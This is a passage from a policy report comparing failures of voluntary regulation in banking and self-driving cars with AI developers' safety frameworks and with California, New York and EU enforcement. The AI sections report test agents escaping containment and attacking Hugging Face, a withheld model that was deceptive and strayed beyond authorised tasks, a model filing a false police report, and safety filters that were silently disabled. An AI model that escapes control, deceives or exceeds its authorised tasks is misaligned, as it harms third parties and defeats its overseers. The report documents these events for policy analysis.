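In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, created a voluntary programme for the largest investment banks. A bank that joined could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital its trading business needed. In return, its parent company accepted SEC supervision. Banks also had a reason to join because the European Union planned to restrict foreign firms that had no supervisor for the whole group.

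The parent company had to keep capital of at least 10 per cent of its "risk-weighted" assets. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of securities and assigns them an average risk weight of 20 per cent. Its weighted assets are $20 billion, so it needs only $2 billion of capital, and its assets can be 50 times its capital. If the right weight was 50 per cent, it should have had $5 billion. A bank could therefore meet the 10 per cent standard with capital of only 2 or 3 per cent of its total assets.

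Models of market risk are especially unreliable when conditions change. If a bank estimates its risk from the last 250 days of trading, 92 per cent of its data 20 trading days into a crisis still come from before the crisis. *The Turner Review* (FSA, 2009), the British regulator's official study of the crash, has a section called "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". The GAO also warned that risk models could greatly underestimate the capital banks needed.

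The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that about 13 SEC staff monitored the banks, in teams of three for each bank, and seven more carried out inspections. The SEC approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them.

The staff noticed many of the right problems. They knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and had failed to update their models. But they did not make the bank reduce its mortgages or its borrowing. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no sign that they had pressed the bank to raise more capital before March 2008, apparently because its capital was above the 10 per cent minimum.

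The programme also required each bank to have enough cash to survive a year without unsecured loans. Its designers assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral. In March 2008 lenders refused to make even these secured loans, and Bear Stearns ran out of cash within a week. By its own figures, it had met the capital and liquidity requirements throughout. By late September Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved to supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

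### Did the 2004 programme cause the banks to fail?

Many people blamed the SEC for removing a limit on debt. ProPublica's *SEC Oversight of Investment Banks Was in Shambles* reported that investment banks' debt soared after the change. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued that the banks failed because they had too little capital and nothing to restrain their borrowing.

Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change* (2012) replied that the investment banks' leverage had been just as high in 1997 and 1998, years before the programme. The old limit also applied to the banks' trading subsidiaries, not their parent companies, and firms could choose a different test instead. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) took a middle view, accepting that the permitted leverage ratio had not changed but pointing out that the SEC had changed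 how firms calculated their capital, which could matter just as much.

The inspector general made no claim about what caused the collapse. But when the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008, he said in an SEC statement that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened supervision.

The evidence against the SEC's supervision is much stronger than the evidence against its rule change. Officials saw the danger building at Bear Stearns and had two years to act on it. The claim that the SEC abolished a strict limit and the banks then borrowed until they failed is probably wrong, since plenty of lenders outside the programme failed too.

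Britain had a similar failure under a different system. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), whose principles-based approach Black studied, expected senior managers to lead in controlling their banks' risks. It had planned to leave up to three years between full assessments of Northern Rock, a fast-growing mortgage lender. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings, and the government later nationalised the bank. A parliamentary inquiry, the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis*, concluded that the FSA had "failed dreadfully in its supervision of the banking sector".

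The FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, then promised more intrusive supervision and a move towards detailed rules, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA signals move away from principles approach*. The FSA alone is hard to blame, because The Independent noted that light-touch regulation had been the political orthodoxy and that Gordon Brown, the prime minister, had endorsed it less than two years earlier. Shortcomings in broad principles are also hard to treat as the only cause. The capital rules were long, detailed and international, and Risk.net's *Turner report published* said that Turner's review had found serious faults in them and in the liquidity rules.

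### Self-driving cars

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, invited companies testing self-driving cars to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 topics, such as crash protection and how the car detects other road users. Companies did not have to write one, and those that did needed no approval from the regulator. By late 2019 only 16 companies had published one, although dozens were testing self-driving cars.

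On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second. It was therefore roughly 110 metres away. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs

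19.7² ÷ (2 × 7) = 28 metres

to stop. But Uber's software could not recognise a pedestrian who was away from a crossing. It classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle by turns, and each time it changed the label it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking.

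The only remaining safeguard was the operator behind the wheel, who was watching a television programme on a phone. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had no safety plan for the test programme and no manager dedicated to safety. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight, and recommended that the federal regulator make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

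Uber had moved its cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California cancelled their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor welcomed the company. Voluntary federal guidance gave states little protection against this kind of competition for investment.

From 2021 the federal regulator required companies to report crashes, but self-assessments remained voluntary. The reporting requirement mattered in October 2023, when a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a much better record. Its researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer injury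 crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Weak regulation can't make a careless company improve, though it may do little harm when the company is careful.

### Which features of speed matter?

Rapid change is most dangerous when the hazard grows faster than people can learn about it and change the rules. If use of a technology doubles every D years, and it takes T years to notice a problem and correct the rule, then use grows in the meantime by a factor of

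2^(T/D).

If use of a technology doubles every two years, it will double during a correction that takes two years, and it would grow 27-fold in the nine and a half years between EPA's voluntary programme and its compulsory rule. The Robens Committee was complaining about this correction time when it criticised slow regulations. NIH shortened it by giving responsibility for the rules to a committee of experts that met several times a year.

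Knowledge also goes out of date. The banks' models relied on data from years when house prices had risen across most of the United States, before lenders started giving mortgages to people they would previously have turned down. Gene-splicing researchers, by contrast, kept using the same weakened strain of *E. coli*, so what they learned in one year still applied in the next.

Feedback can be misleading as well as slow. Risky mortgage securities earned good profits until 2007, which made the banks that avoided them look timid. Self-driving cars give quicker feedback, except about deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 90 million miles, so a company would have to drive about 270 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were safer. Uber had driven a few million miles. It could have learned much more from near misses and from the times its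 operators took over.

Competition puts anyone who waits at a disadvantage. The SEC was under pressure to keep American banks competitive with foreign ones, and the fear before the crisis was that US rules required banks to hold too much capital. Berg's group avoided part of this problem by asking all laboratories to pause together, so none fell behind by being careful. The San Francisco team's shortcut shows that this restraint weakened once a valuable result was within reach.

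The size of the first steps probably matters most. A laboratory can run one experiment in a sealed room, then destroy the bacteria. Bear Stearns could not test a market crash on a small scale, and once its mortgage securities were in trouble, it could not sell them without pushing prices down further. A test car falls in between. Each trip is short and the company can stop the fleet overnight, but it can't reverse a death.

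### Why did gene research do better than banking?

The good outcome was partly luck. If spliced bacteria had been as dangerous as some people feared in 1974, a single escape could have caused an epidemic, and the later failures of local committees suggest that escapes were possible. But luck does not explain why the rules changed with the evidence.

Gene scientists could test the danger directly and safely by putting virus DNA into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. NIH and the British advisory group published their reasoning, so critics outside the field could argue with it. The banks' models were private, and the few SEC staff who saw them had trouble persuading the banks to change anything.

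The two regimes also put the burden of proof on different parties. Biologists had to follow strict precautions until they could show that looser ones were safe. The SEC let banks use their own models from the start, and its staff then needed a reason to intervene. When Bear Stearns' mortgage holdings grew beyond the bank's own limits, it was free to carry on because no official stopped it.

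## What do AI developers' safety frameworks promise, and have they kept to them?

An AI developer's safety framework is a set of limits that the company writes for itself, like Bear Stearns' cap on mortgages. Developers have kept some of their promises even when this required a real sacrifice. OpenAI gave up a planned release in September 2026 because the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But companies have also loosened several promises shortly before keeping them would have become burdensome. One of Anthropic's main safeguards also did not cover part of its traffic for eleven months.

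### What do the frameworks cover?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

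| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and loss of control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a designated safety officer | Senior leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
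| Outside review | Compulsory in two situations | Optional | "Where required or appropriate" |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting a trust | The company | The company |

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

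Anthropic's core list leaves out cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds the omission odd.

Anthropic also separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate research, every developer show that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

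Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must also approve. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Each year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

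Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before the company releases a model widely, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The safety case for a North Sea platform instead goes to a regulator, which can reject it. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stronger security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. But the review calls the governance section "thin" and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

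Meta and xAI published shorter frameworks in 2025. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe its staff could find no way to prevent. xAI's required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a standard honesty test. Outsiders can check numerical limits like these, but the honesty limit still allows frequent lying.

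### What have the companies changed?

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's 2023 framework matched each level of capability with safeguards, and that the company promised to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the next set of safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

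Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. It now promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build an equally capable model, or if all competitors that will soon build one can show that they have the danger under control and Anthropic can't yet match them. Competition is most likely to lead to shortcuts when several companies are close together and some are careless, but in that situation Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

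The argument is partly reasonable, because no single company can arrange a joint pause like the one Paul Berg's group of gene scientists called for in 1974. But Anthropic changed the promise because of its competitors, not because it had learned that the models were less dangerous.

It also added duties in 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, lists its safety goals in a public roadmap and records whether it meets them. The trust has been able to demand outside reviews since April.

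Many other revisions were smaller:

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full assessments instead of three | Constant testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops promising that its security will withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk barely changes |
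| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for new kinds of weapon | The new wording better fits the threat it fears |
| July 2026 | Anthropic guarantees unredacted risk reports to 200 employees instead of most of its staff | Some details are too sensitive to share as the company grows |

The timing of two of these changes invites suspicion. Anthropic narrowed its security promise eight days before it launched the first model that had to meet the standard. It also raised its weapons threshold from AI that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups to make new weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold. The company has since acknowledged that they may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its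 bioweapon filters off*.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite improved its safety framework in some ways and weakened it in others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer, and better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but criticized it for not specifying how reliable the safeguards had to be. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to dropping persuasion from the risks covered, since the earlier version had included the risk of a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their beliefs.

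In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its older framework, where it chose the risks itself. OpenAI (2026) still calls that framework the foundation of its approach.

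### How did one threshold work in practice?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best documented. AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger forward, leaving less time to prepare. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

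Doubling the rate of progress means doing two years' work in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate it would be

9² = 81-fold.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. The second revision, which took effect on 8 July, clarified that a speedup from AI is not enough by itself to meet the threshold. For example, if progress from other sources fell to half its usual rate and AI assistance doubled what was left, overall progress would stay at its usual rate. The threshold would not be met, even though research would be going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would continue rather than accelerate. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

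The cut-off date for evidence in Anthropic's August risk report was one week later, on 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

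METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which in Anthropic's example would mean a 76-fold yearly improvement instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

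METR's broader estimate, from October, was that progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. In the same example, METR's range corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 17-fold and 729-fold. A measurement that uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Less than two" was therefore defensible, but it wrongly suggested to readers that progress was clearly below the threshold.

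This was METR's second objection of the year. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

On 2 November Anthropic warned, in a filing for its stock-market flotation, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that the model had not met the threshold. The next day Anthropic announced in an amended filing that the company had met it, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

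Acting on a forecast was the cautious choice, because evidence of faster progress comes after the research is done. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### What did crossing the threshold change?

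Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model this dangerous without adequate safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold mainly brings forward work that the company had already planned. In its public roadmap, Anthropic had thought AI might reach this point as soon as early 2027, and expected to have finished most of the preparations by then. The threshold arrived earlier, with the work in mixed condition:

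- Anthropic finished its automated system for attacking its own safeguards ahead of schedule. It compared the system with outsiders who had been paid to find ways past its biological-weapons filters. Across 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once.
- It built trial versions of highly secure computing environments, but did little on the physical security that would have to go with them.
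- Its central records of AI development were not due until January 2027.
- It retired its main alignment goal in October while it thought about what should replace it. One part had been to check a sample of training data for conflicts with the principles it wants its models to follow. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed.

The threshold should also make outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports. But that rule applies to individual models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest model has not. A determination about future models may therefore leave reviews of current models voluntary, unless the trust asks for one.

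### Anthropic's missing filters

In May 2025 Anthropic said it used "real-time classifier guards" to block dangerous requests, with exemptions for some users. These guards are separate programs that detect requests about biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models.

According to The Next Web, which drew on the August risk report, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the models' filters and the logs that would have shown they were off. About 50,000 people had access to the models and exchanged around 133 million messages with them. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often too loosely to stop even an amateur who wanted to make a weapon.

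Anthropic later had a model search every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident, contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters.

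The missing filters probably did little harm, but they show how far daily practice can depart from a framework without anyone noticing. Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the filters were still missing, and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that it has other problems of this kind. It deserves some credit for disclosing this, since no outsider could have discovered it.

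### OpenAI's disputed release

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. A new Californian law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law.

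According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It said its experts and substitute tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test for the ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, promised to clarify it, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

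OpenAI wrote the clause, interpreted it, chose the substitute tests and judged the results. Its interpretation may be what the drafters meant, but courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a safety promise should be read at least as strictly.

### Has OpenAI ever held a model back?

OpenAI was more cautious later in the year. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason to act is sensible when tests are unreliable, and it meant that OpenAI needed evidence that Astra lacked the capability.

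In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a frontier developer will give up something valuable for safety. The loss was limited because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. The published thresholds played little part in the decision, since they measure what a model can do and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Readers of the framework could not have predicted the decision, and the framework would have given them no grounds to object if OpenAI had released the model anyway.

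xAI missed a simpler promise. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it took about six.

### How do independent assessors score them?

In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from every existing framework would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their rivals already do. The rest may reflect criteria that nobody yet knows how to meet for AI.

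The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In December 2025 its panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured compliance more directly in 2025, but they studied promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023 rather than the frameworks. They looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept those promises. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. For protecting models from theft, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

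All three exercises rely mostly on what companies publish. A secretive company with good security would score badly, while Anthropic's missing filters would not have lowered its score until the company disclosed that they were missing. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions.

### When is a changed promise a broken one?

The developers argue that a framework nobody could revise would soon be useless or harmful. Anthropic's 2023 policy prescribed particular tests and required stronger safeguards once a model reached a specified level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company concluded that this level did not justify those safeguards. It also found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The Robens Committee made much the same complaint about regulations that described obsolete machinery.

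This is a good argument for changing how a company measures a danger, but a weaker one for changing what the company must do once it finds one. The American gene-splicing rules loosened only as evidence of safety came in. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its pause pledge because of competition, which readers can see because the company publishes its reasons and keeps a log of changes. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. That is the right distinction to draw, but the company itself decides whether a goal is being lowered for that reason.

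A fair test would judge a company's handling of each model by the wording in force when it started training that model. Companies could then revise thresholds as they learned more, but could not move one that a finished model was about to cross. Under this test, Anthropic would have had to judge the models it already had in May 2026 by the old weapons threshold. OpenAI could clarify its disputed clause, but the ambiguous version would still apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

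## Who can check and punish AI developers?

OpenAI interpreted its own ambiguous clause, but a court can now disagree with its interpretation. California can sue a large developer for breaking its published framework, New York will be able to do so from January 2027, and the European Union can impose much bigger fines. No developer is publicly known to have been penalized under any of these laws. None of the laws makes a company wait for official approval of its framework, and only the EU's law clearly lets officials demand access to a model and test it.

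### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to write, publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. The company can rewrite the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

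With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Office reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect companies or order changes. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the Office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

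Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, made a second complaint in September. OpenAI's newer framework commits it to placing every new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its three main releases between June and September, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assessed them under its older framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

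This complaint looks stronger than the first, because anyone can check whether the tiers were published. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that omission a mistake.

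The gap comes from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, there must be harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Companies can therefore leave many precursor events unreported.

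California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order. The order would make OpenAI stop its risky testing, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that:

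- the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it;
- OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, while deliberately leaving out safeguards that its released models have;
- OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

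California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A British offshore inspector can go to a platform and look at its maintenance records, but Bonta has had to ask for documents and then argue about what he received.

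California's Attorney General has a little more influence over OpenAI than over its rivals. When the company restructured in 2025, he obtained concessions intended to ensure it would prioritise safety, according to his statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

Campaign groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can try suing under the unfair-competition law. Four did so in November, seeking a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several of the companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

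### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a first violation could originally have cost a company up to $10 million and a later one up to $30 million, but that amendments reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million. The final version also dropped mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protections but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

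New York has gone further than California in one respect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, and large developers will pay towards the cost of oversight. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, so it could tighten the rules without new legislation. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

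Since 2 August 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has required companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to test and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) details how a company can meet the Act. A company that signs it must send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, its safety framework and a report on each model it releases. It normally needs outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show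 that it meets the Act some other way, much as a British employer that doesn't follow an approved code has to show that it met the law some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

| | California | New York | European Union |
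|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Who approves the framework | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can require changes |
| Who may inspect | Nobody, though the attorney general can use subpoenas | May depend on the new office's rules | The Commission |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
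| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Known penalties | None | None possible yet | None |

The code's list of incidents to report within five days includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so it would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is less clear how the code applies to an experimental model that the company has never released in Europe.

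The American laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

### Are the fines large enough?

In the earlier example of the incentive model, a $50 million precaution was worth only $20 million to the company. The expected fine for leaving it out, p × F, therefore had to reach $30 million. With the actual maximum penalties, and a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the results are:

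| | Maximum fine (F) | Chance of punishment (p) needed |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Over 100%, because even a certain fine covers a thirtieth of the gap |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | Over 100%, because even a certain fine covers a tenth of the gap |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | 2% |

So the American fines are far too small to make a company take an expensive precaution, while the European fine could be large enough even if the Commission rarely caught anyone.

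This calculation has several weaknesses. It uses invented figures for the cost and benefit of the precaution. California's limit applies to each violation, and SB 53 does not define how to count them. If each missing risk tier were a separate violation, OpenAI's three releases, with four dangers each, would make 12 violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million. The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which could easily cost a large company more than $1 million.

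The fines are better suited to making companies publish information. If writing up a risk assessment costs $200,000 and a company has a 50 per cent chance of a $1 million fine for not doing it, the expected fine is $500,000, so complying is cheaper.

A bigger problem is that California punishes companies for breaking promises they didn't have to make. A company will almost never be in breach if it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing, rather than to pause under stated conditions. Raising California's fine without setting minimum standards might therefore lead companies to write vaguer frameworks.

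### What kind of regulation is this?

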